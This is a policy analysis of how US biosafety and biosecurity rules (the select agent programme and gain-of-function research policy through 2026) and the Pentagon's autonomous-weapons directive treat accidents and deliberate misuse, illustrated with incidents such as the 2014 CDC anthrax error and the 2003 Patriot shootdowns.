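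The wording of the 2002 law shows that Congress had terrorism in mind. The law told officials to set security requirements according to risk, and the only risk it named there was use in domestic or international terrorism. Congress added release, theft and loss in December 2022, according to the legislative notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the statute. But the 2002 law also dealt with safety. It required proper training for people who handled the agents and required the health secretary to tell Congress each year about releases as well as thefts and losses.

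The agencies that run the programme now say its purpose is to ensure both the safety and the security of research. This makes it a partial example of a single remedy for both accidents and misuse, because most of it was created in response to terrorism but officials present the whole programme as protection against accidents too.

### Thefts, losses and releases

Incident reports suggest that theft is not the main problem in these laboratories. In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, such as a laboratory using up a sample without updating its inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory found the missing material. The 2019 figures were similar, with no thefts, 13 losses and 219 releases, according to a government report quoted by Judicial Watch, an American group that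 obtains official records.

The programme's definition of a "release" includes the exposure of one worker inside the laboratory as well as an escape into the outside world. In 2024, 231 of the releases involved such an exposure. Laboratories gave medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people, none of whom fell ill.

Laboratories outside the registration system, where the security rules barely apply, reported 190 of the 273 releases, and their staff made up 876 of the 945 people who received medical attention. These are often hospital or diagnostic laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and only later learn that it contained *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness. A background check would not prevent such an exposure, but a doctor's warning to expect *Brucella* might.

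The causes of releases support the same conclusion. In an earlier annual tally quoted by Judicial Watch, 138 of 193 releases came from people handling agents outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Most of the rest involved failed protective clothing, needle sticks, spills and broken equipment.

A fatal accident can also involve an agent that is not on the regulated list. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since 2003. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago, died after being infected with a weakened strain of plague. Regulators had excluded the strain from the rules because it was weakened, so his death does not appear in the programme's record.

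These counts show that accidents are far more common than thefts, and that vetting and inventories do little about the usual causes of accidents. They don't show that the security rules are useless, since there could be zero thefts either because the rules work or because almost nobody tried to steal anything. Nor does 273 to zero measure relative danger, since none of the releases in 2024 made anyone ill, while the 2001 letters killed five people.

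### The cost to research

Security rules could make laboratories less safe if they diverted money and attention from safety. No study has measured this directly, but in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues examined how research changed after the two laws. They counted papers and traced co-authorship among scientists who worked on anthrax and Ebola. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the select agent rules, for comparison.

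The researchers, led by Elizabeth Casman, found that after 2002 the field published more papers, attracted more new authors and had more collaboration between institutions. But authors left at a higher rate, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers, and each paper cost two to five times as much. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman said that anthrax research produced an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards.

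It is hard to say how much of this fall the laws caused. Government funding for biodefence rose sharply at the same time, and some of it paid for new laboratories or vaccine development, which may produce few papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* does not settle this, because *Klebsiella* research had no similar funding increase. Papers per dollar also don't measure accidental spills. The study supports, at most, the conclusion that compliance was probably expensive. According to the review *Pathogen Security*, Casadevall and Relman had worried that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable to the attacks the rules were meant to prevent.

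### Thomas Butler's missing vials

Some of the first people to face the new penalties were scientists with no apparent wish to hurt anyone. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that he faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could damage his hopes of a military career.

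A much larger case began in January 2003, when Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived. Butler soon signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later withdrew it. Investigators found no sign that terrorists had taken them.

Prosecutors charged Butler with 69 offences. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 other counts. Three concerned a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without following the rules on permits and labels. The other 44 concerned payments for research contracts. He received a two-year prison sentence.

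The FBI had good reason to take the report seriously, since nobody could rule out theft on the first day and the anthrax case was still unsolved. The jury also found that Butler had broken the law, but other researchers could see that he had reported missing samples and gone to prison, mostly for offences unrelated to the samples. In August 2003 the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the attorney general with concerns about the effect on other scientists. If the prosecution made researchers less willing to report problems, it made accidents harder to prevent. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how many researchers it deterred.

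### An infection at Texas A&M

Texas A&M University kept a laboratory accident quiet. In February 2006 one of its researchers caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*. The rules required the university to report the exposure immediately to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent programme. The university did not report it until April 2007, after a watchdog group called the Sunshine Project had started asking for its records.

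The CDC ordered the university to stop all its select agent work that June, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. Without the select agent rules, the CDC would have had much less power to stop the work or obtain the payment. The programme's duty to report releases therefore helped with accident prevention, but only after outsiders had uncovered the accident. The programme's vetting and locked doors had no bearing on how the researcher became infected.

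The penalty gave other universities reason to report promptly if they expected to be found out and to keep quiet otherwise.

### Live anthrax at the CDC

In June 2014 the CDC had an accident of its own. Staff in its bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta wanted to give colleagues dead anthrax bacteria for an experiment, so they treated a sample with acid, using a method that nobody had shown to kill anthrax spores. After 24 hours nothing had grown on the test plates, and they sent the material to laboratories that were not equipped to handle live anthrax. About a week later a worker noticed bacteria growing on one of the plates. Dozens of employees might have been exposed, but none fell ill.

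In its own investigation, the CDC blamed the mistake mainly on the lack of an approved written plan for the work. It also noted that a harmless strain would have been good enough for the experiment. The people involved worked in a laboratory that existed because of bioterrorism. The government trusted them with anthrax and they meant no harm, so security rules made no difference to the mistake.

In 2015 the US military discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had for years been shipping live anthrax to laboratories that expected dead samples. The shipments had continued after the CDC published its findings on an earlier failure. Since 2017 the select agent regulations have required laboratories to validate their methods for killing pathogens, which is a measure against accidents.

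### The case for the programme

The programme does much more than counterterrorism, although some critics describe it as only that. Its inspectors check biosafety as well as security, and they made 196 inspections in 2024. Outsiders can count 273 releases only because the rules require laboratories to report them. Inventories also help after an accident, because a laboratory that knows what it holds can work out sooner what someone was exposed to.

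The strongest argument for vetting is the case of Bruce Ivins, whom the government blames for the letters. If Ivins did send them, he already had authorized access to anthrax, and better locks would not have stopped him. The Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 people with approved access at the end of 2024. FBI records checks led to 18 people being barred that year, seven for being in the country unlawfully and six for serious criminal convictions.

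This kind of check probably would not have stopped Ivins, a long-serving American scientist who kept his access for years after the laws took effect. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness, and that his medical records contained enough to disqualify him if the Army had looked at them. Vetting might have worked, but only if it had gone much deeper than a search of criminal and immigration databases.

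In a 2010 order reprinted by CustomsMobile, President Obama told officials to single out the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, now called Tier 1. He asked an expert panel to recommend ways to ensure that staff with access to them were reliable. He also asked the panel to consider shortening the overall list of agents, and warned that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. It makes sense to put the strictest security where misuse would do the most damage, but the same ranking does not necessarily show where accidents are most likely.

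### Reporting without blame

Compulsory reports have not given the United States a full picture of laboratory accidents. They cover only listed agents, and people may worry about the consequences of making them. The government also runs confidential hotlines for concerns about safety or security, but since 2015 these have received no more than five reports a year. That could mean there was little to report, or that few people knew about the hotlines or trusted them. Laboratory workers might well hesitate to use the hotlines because the reports go to inspectors general, whose work includes investigating violations.

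In aviation, by contrast, pilots have been able since 1976 to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. In 2009 a federal task force recommended a voluntary, non-punitive reporting system for high-containment laboratories, and a government advisory panel made a similar recommendation after the CDC accident.

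The most prominent current proposal is broader. In 2025 David Gillum, a biosafety specialist, called for a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency to take over the oversight now spread across the government. In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, a winter 2026 forum on the proposal in Issues in Science and Technology, a former adviser to a congressional commission on biotechnology supports the idea and complains that the government watches a small part of research closely and much of the rest hardly at all. A former FBI agent writes that the earliest warnings of trouble came from people, such as a graduate student who noticed something odd or a facility manager who saw work that did not fit its stated purpose, and never from select agent lists.

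Laboratory staff are the people best placed to notice a faulty glove or a sloppy procedure, but the contributors do not discuss how to protect someone who reports an accident. A single agency could make that harder, because staff would be reporting their mistakes to the same body that looked for thieves and terrorists. The agency could avoid this problem by following the aviation model and sending accident reports to an independent office with no power to punish.

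That office could take reports of spills and torn gloves. Reports of missing vials would still have to go to the FBI as well, since any of the vials could have been stolen.

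## Engineered influenza and the rules on gain-of-function research

In 2011, ten years after the anthrax letters, a dispute began over influenza research. American officials worried that someone would copy two bird flu experiments to make a weapon. By 2014 the main argument had shifted from misuse to accidents, with critics more worried that such a virus would escape from a laboratory. The government had also switched from withholding details of the experiments to withholding funding for such research.

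Both experiments were gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or to infect a new species. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures before an outbreak.

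### Two experiments on bird flu

In the early 2000s the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that two laboratories wanted to know which genetic changes would let the virus spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led a separate team at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Each team produced a version of the virus that spread more easily between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for both projects.

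Fouchier described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations in his virus already existed in natural bird flu strains, though not all in the same one. This could mean that a similar virus was already evolving naturally, which would make his results a valuable warning. It also meant that a list of the mutations might help someone with bad intentions.

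The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. Its members feared that these details, including the specific genetic changes, would help someone build an influenza-based weapon.

Withholding details guards only against misuse. It did nothing about the viruses already in the two laboratories' freezers. It also had a drawback, because officials monitoring bird flu needed the same list of mutations that the board wanted to keep from terrorists.

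In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Members now thought the papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm, and that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. Both papers appeared in full within a few months. The government also issued a policy that spring on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could use to do serious harm.

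Some people had worried about accidents from the start. *A Plea for Caution*, from February 2012, describes the worst case as a pandemic that begins with an accidental release, and proposes restricting the work to a few laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest grade of containment. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, a 2013 summary of the debate, gives inadvertent release as the chief "biosecurity" concern, although that is a biosafety problem.

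Influenza researchers had also announced a 60-day pause in early 2012, which ended up lasting more than eight months. It kept participating laboratories from making more such viruses, so it gave some protection against accidents even though the official argument was about weapons.

### From withholding details to withholding money

The accident argument gained support when scientists proposed more experiments. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) recount in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that 22 virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* about their interest in making another bird flu strain, H7N9, transmissible through the air among mammals. No international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

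In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (May 2014), Lipsitch and Galvani applied the Nuremberg Code, a set of ethical rules for medical experiments. They read it as allowing an experiment that puts human lives at risk only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough to offset the danger and no safer method would bring the same benefits. They considered both accidental and deliberate release. Their test applies to the experiment, not the published paper, so a scientist whose experiment failed it would have to do different research.

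The CDC's anthrax accident followed in June. That October the government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. A funding pause keeps laboratories that depend on government money from creating dangerous new viruses, which lowers the risk of both theft and escape, but it couldn't withdraw the details published in 2012.

This case comes close to showing whether framing matters. The research, the leading scientists and the main funder were the same in 2014 as in 2011, but the argument and the remedy had changed. By then, however, officials had also just seen accidents at their own laboratories, and there was little point in withholding information that was already public. The new framing may have led to the pause, or both may have been responses to the accidents.

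### A thousand years or 33 billion

Later in 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby tried to put a number on the danger. They multiplied the probability that a laboratory causes a pandemic in a given year by the number of people the pandemic would kill. A summary by Daniel Rozell, quoted in Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), gives their figures for one laboratory working for one year at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade:

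| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of causing a pandemic | 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 2 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The high estimate is correct, since 0.001 × 1.4 billion is 1.4 million, but the low one should not be 2,000, because 0.0001 × 2 million is 200. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would give 2,000, so a zero is probably missing from the summary. A second calculation in the same passage, based on infections per worker, supports this. It puts the chance of a pandemic at 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year, with at least 10,000 expected deaths. That minimum also requires a pandemic that kills 20 million (0.0005 × 20 million = 10,000).

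The estimated risk from one worker in the second calculation is higher than that from a whole laboratory in the first. The two calculations use different infection records, and the gap gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the data.

Expected deaths are an average over many possible years. At the high estimate, a laboratory would cause a pandemic in one year out of 1,000 and none in the other 999. The estimates apply only to laboratories that work on viruses of this kind. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 1,362 level-3 facilities in the United States in 2008. If all of them had carried the same risk, they would have caused a pandemic about every seven years even at the low estimate.

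Fouchier started from the same data but took into account the special precautions in the Rotterdam laboratory. He estimated that a pandemic would start there once every 33 billion years. Even if that pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year. The two sides could therefore agree on how deadly a pandemic would be. They disagreed about whether infections at ordinary laboratories predict the risk at his, and about how much its extra precautions lower the chance that a worker becomes infected and passes the virus on.

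Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is equivalent to one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier's figure, if it also refers to one laboratory, is about 3 million to 33 million times lower. Seven safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would explain a 10-million-fold difference, but only if they fail independently. The CDC's anthrax accident gives reason to doubt that they do, because one mistake there defeated several barriers at once.

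Fouchier's estimate is so low that anyone less than completely sure of his reasoning should use a much higher one. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that he has made a serious mistake and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate is right. The yearly risk is then at least 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million, which is 3,300 times Fouchier's figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has a weak point, because laboratory records provide a good deal of evidence about how often workers become infected but very little about how often an infection would turn into a pandemic. American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, which included 11 infections. Nobody died, and nobody passed the infection on. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the pathogens in those laboratories do not spread easily between people, whereas a gain-of-function influenza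 virus might.

### Gryphon Scientific's two answers

During the funding pause, NIH commissioned a longer study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. Its 2016 report assessed accidents and deliberate acts separately. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives the main results. Gryphon estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year that accidents across all American research of this type would cause a global pandemic, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years. It concluded that the risks from misuse were about as serious as those from an accidental outbreak.

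*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* then uses these findings to estimate the worldwide risk. It doubles the accident figure to include misuse and multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which gives a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. This range does not separate the accident estimate from the two adjustments. The doubling rests on a judgement that accident and misuse risks are similar in size, and the multiplication by four assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones.

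Misuse is harder to estimate because it depends on what a hostile person decides to do. Selgelid's article describes such risks as especially difficult, if not impossible, to estimate with confidence, while past accidents at least provide some data. This may have helped the accident argument politically, since its supporters could offer figures. Misuse is not less dangerous because it lacks similar figures, and Gryphon concluded that the two risks deserved about equal concern.

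### The 2017 framework

The government ended the pause in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A panel had to review any work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind before the department funded it. The panel considered whether the scientists could work safely and securely, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a less risky method would work.

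Safe working conditions and response plans address laboratory accidents, and physical security addresses misuse. Choosing a less risky experiment can help with both. The older policies on dual-use research, which dealt with misuse of the results, stayed in force alongside the framework, so a virologist could face two reviews with different definitions. The framework did not cover privately funded work.

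### COVID-19

The pandemic that began in 2019 made a laboratory escape much easier to imagine. People still disagree about how it started. Some think the virus may have come from a laboratory, possibly after scientists engineered it. Others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

Whether the virus came from an animal or escaped from a laboratory, there was no attack. The argument over its origin therefore drew attention in the policy debate to accidents, even without being settled. A person who thought an escape unlikely could still conclude that a few experiments were not worth a small chance of another pandemic.

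The same uncertainty can also be a reason to do more research. In *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, the virologist Wendy Barclay of Imperial College London points out that most viruses that make people ill used to infect only animals, and that viruses are jumping from animals to humans more often. If scientists can trace how a virus adapts to humans, health systems can prepare. Barclay accepts that the work carries risks, and wants funders, regulators and researchers to agree on global guardrails.

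### One policy with two categories

In May 2024 the White House science office combined the rules for dual-use research with those for research on pandemic pathogens. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set a common procedure for both kinds of research but kept them in separate categories.

Category 1 dealt with misuse. It covered experiments on listed pathogens and toxins that could, for example, make them spread more easily or resist treatment, if someone could misapply the results to do serious harm. Category 2 covered experiments likely to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. These were judged by how great a threat the pathogen might pose, whether released by accident or on purpose. Reviewers also had to assess the risk that someone would misuse the findings.

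A university committee weighed the risks of each project in either category against its benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency then decided whether to approve a Category 1 project. Category 2 projects also went to a department-level panel. The policy defined biosafety and biosecurity separately, so reviewers could ask about leaks and theft in the same meeting without confusing them.

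The policy did not cover organisations that received no federal funding, and it offered only voluntary guidance for purely computational work. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy would vastly expand the number of pathogens and experiments that needed review and place heavy new burdens on researchers and committees. COGR also described the policy as covering pathogens that could cause great harm "through misuse", which leaves out accidents, the main reason for Category 2.

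Nobody found out how well the arrangement would work, because the policy was up for revision or replacement before it took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and President Trump signed the order to revise or replace it the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

### The order of May 2025

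In Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accused the previous administration of recklessness and wrote that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices". His complaint was mainly about accidents in laboratories without adequate safeguards and in countries where the United States could not expect anyone to enforce biosafety rules.

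The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. It also ended funding for such research in China, other "countries of concern", and countries with inadequate oversight. These measures reduce the risks of both accident and misuse, provided nobody else funds the same experiments. One part of the order, aimed specifically at misuse, called for companies that sell synthetic DNA to improve their screening so that they would notice attempts to buy dangerous sequences.

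In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomed some of the order's steps but warned that the order threatened research needed for pandemic preparedness. It also wrote of preventing "accidental and deliberate misuse of biology", a phrase that classes both an accident such as a torn glove and a terrorist attack as misuse.

The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy. They took more than 14 months.

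### The policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and its predecessors and drops the two categories. Research now counts as dangerous gain-of-function work if it is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or better able to evade immunity, or recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund such research. An independent panel must first review any project that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes.

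The policy defines those consequences to include the uncontrolled spread of a pathogen and an "information hazard", which is harm from spreading true information, such as a recipe for a weapon. One legal term therefore covers an escape, a theft and a dangerous publication. The policy still defines biosafety and biosecurity separately, but it no longer assigns each project to one or the other.

| Duty in the 2026 policy | Effect on accidents | Effect on misuse |
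|---|---|---|
| No federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research | Fewer dangerous pathogens that could escape | Fewer pathogens to steal and results to copy |
| Training and supervision of laboratory staff | Fewer errors | Little effect |
| Strict cybersecurity | Little effect | Harder to steal data |
| Limits on physical access | Keeps out untrained people | Keeps out thieves |
| Telling journals about the work before submitting a paper | None | Gives editors time to consider whether details are dangerous |
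| Stopping work and reporting within 24 hours if it may have become dangerous | Limits exposure to an unexpected result | Limits what a thief could take |

The policy requires a "risk mitigation plan" for projects that go to the independent panel. Apart from changes to the experiment itself, the safeguards it names for this plan are all security measures: cybersecurity, access limits, control over transfers of technology, and care with publication. It does not mention air filters, protective clothing or treatment for an exposed worker, though the list is not exhaustive and other biosafety rules still apply. Supporters of the policy cite the possibility of a laboratory accident, but the precautions it lists mostly protect against spying and theft.

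The rules also set the same maximum penalty for honest mistakes and deception. A scientist can lose federal funding for up to five years for failing to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous, or for lying on the form. Agencies may treat the two differently, but a researcher who finds a worrying result late has a reason to stay quiet about having missed it. Up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous may be audited each year, which should deter lying.

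### Vague terms and tuberculosis

Both scientists who want stricter rules and those who don't have criticized the policy. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction, Lipsitch says the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research.

The policy uses "a substantial risk" for research it bans and "could potentially" for research it sends to review, but it defines neither phrase. It defines "has the potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by experts, but sets no point at which a non-trivial risk becomes substantial. Its definition of "significant negative societal consequences" begins with an event that has "a substantially negative outcome", which is nearly circular, though it also gives examples such as a surge in hospital admissions.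 *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* had already called for a more precise definition of the experiments that raise safety concerns.

The definition in the 2025 order was broad enough to affect tuberculosis research. Huxiu reports that officials paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The 2024 policy had explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list, and the bacterium hardly fit Category 2, which covered pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably. Under the 2025 order, a project could attract attention because it involved drug resistance, even though the bacterium was unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that critics of gain-of-function research feared.

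Even so, a scientist can create a dangerous pathogen that no official has thought to list, so the 2026 policy covers any biological agent. Better definitions of the outcomes would address much of the criticism without going back to a list.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects to the remedy as well as the wording. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the research safely. Those measures would help prevent accidents, but they would do less to prevent theft and nothing to stop someone from copying a published result.

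One passage of the policy gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, and another gave them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, uses the shorter deadline, which passed on 17 November 2026. It says that paused projects must wait for NIH's own requirements. NIH does not appear to have published those requirements by early December, so the projects were probably still on hold then.

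### The case for one review

There are good reasons to review the risks of accident and misuse together. An experiment that makes a virus more transmissible creates a virus that could leak or be stolen, and results that others could copy. A single committee can consider all of these risks at once and notice conflicts, such as a plan to restrict information that other laboratories need to handle the virus safely. Two separate committees might each approve a project whose combined risk is too high.

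The government also argues that one set of rules is easier to follow. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, describes the new policy as a clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. This criticism of the old rules is fair for those before 2024, when a researcher might have had to satisfy two overlapping policies. But the complaints about vague terms make it harder to accept that the new standard is clear.

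The argument for a shared definition is strongest when the remedy is to stop the research, because that blocks every route from it to a pandemic. Once officials allow an experiment, they have to choose safeguards against both accidents and misuse. The 2024 policy would have allowed for this with one procedure and two categories. The 2026 policy puts experts in biosafety, biosecurity and law enforcement on the same panel. They could still consider accidents and misuse separately, but the policy doesn't require them to record a finding on each.

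Meanwhile, the government is working on separate rules for each risk. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a new biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards in NIH-supported laboratories, whereas the current policy covers only genetically engineered material. NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026) lists the incidents that institutions would have to report, including suspected laboratory infections, leaks that could endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest containment levels. A new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA addresses misuse.

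### Research without federal money

All of these rules are tied to federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the screening system leaves out anyone who isn't a federal grantee, and that Congress could close this gap by passing legislation that has already been drafted. The proposed biosafety policy would apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

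The July 2026 policy reaches slightly further. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must also check its privately funded projects and report any that may be dangerous. The policy strongly encourages the university to stop those projects but does not require it. A company with no federal funding has no duties under the policy, which only encourages it to comply and warns that not doing so could affect future grants and contracts. If the company holds a listed pathogen, the select agent rules still apply.

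The policy also leaves out research done purely on computers, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

In the 2025 order, Trump asked for a strategy within 180 days to govern and limit dangerous research done without federal funding, along with proposals for any new laws the strategy needed. That deadline passed on 1 November 2025. A footnote to the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take an act of Congress and leaves the next steps to a working group.

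## Autonomous weapons in United States military policy

The US military had a single definition covering both accidents and hostile acts long before officials wrote one for virus research. Since 2012 the Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The policy treats both a programmer's mistake and an enemy cyberattack as possible causes of a "failure".

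### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, is meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. Unintended engagements include attacks on the wrong target and unacceptable collateral damage.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 with nearly the same definition of failure. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a failure as a loss of intended function, "actual or perceived", or an inability to perform as intended. The listed causes include human error, malfunctions, coding errors and unexpected situations on the battlefield. They also include enemy cyberattacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals).

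The 2012 version also warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version uses a broader phrase that covers any interference by unauthorized parties. It also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense in 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

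### What the definition favours

Because enemy action counts as a cause of failure, testers have to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, not just on a quiet test range. They also have to show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, which would help after they discover a bug or a new enemy trick.

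The directive also requires anti-tamper mechanisms, clear information about what the system is doing, and procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

Three senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three have to approve them again before the military fields them. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the expected enemy countermeasures can require a new review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 version of the directive said this waiver did not cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but another part of it still requires a legal review.

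Some weapons do not need senior approval. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment, not people. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design and testing requirements.

Despite the shared definition, the directive keeps safety and cybersecurity engineering separate. For safety, it refers designers to Military Standard 882E, under which engineers list hazards and rate each one by severity and probability. Cybersecurity is covered by DoD Instruction 8500.01. Different specialists do the work in each area, and senior reviewers see the results together.

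### What the directive leaves to other rules

If a commander deliberately orders an autonomous weapon to attack civilians and it does so, there has been neither a failure nor an unintended engagement, because the weapon performed as intended and hit the people the commander meant to hit. The directive requires commanders and operators to obey the law of war, but it leaves enforcement to military justice and the Pentagon's law-of-war programme.

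It also leaves sales and transfers to existing rules on arms exports and the disclosure of technology. Better testing would not prevent a foreign buyer from using a perfectly reliable weapon to commit a massacre.

These omissions are reasonable if people see the directive as a policy for making weapons behave as their commanders intend. They become a problem if officials present it as the answer to every worry about autonomous weapons, including both accidents and misuse.

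The directive does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that are not weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that it is uncertain how the policy would treat AI agents that analyse incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. Such an agent might choose the target without being part of the weapon.

### The Patriot shootings

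The best-known accidents with highly automated American weapons happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and involved the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

A British military inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria for recognising such missiles were broad because they reflected many models from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

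In the second case, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew readied its launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired. The false track happened to lead the missiles towards a real aircraft.

Narrower criteria, working identification equipment and different training might have saved the three airmen. Cybersecurity would not have, because no enemy deceived either battery. The enemy still mattered, though, because fear of an attack can cause an accident even if no attack takes place. Crews who expect incoming missiles have good reason to fire early, and a system that reacts fast enough to stop a missile leaves them little time to notice that the target is a friendly plane.

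### Scharre on operational risk

Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, he examined what might happen when such weapons fail. He drew on the normal accident theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone is careful.

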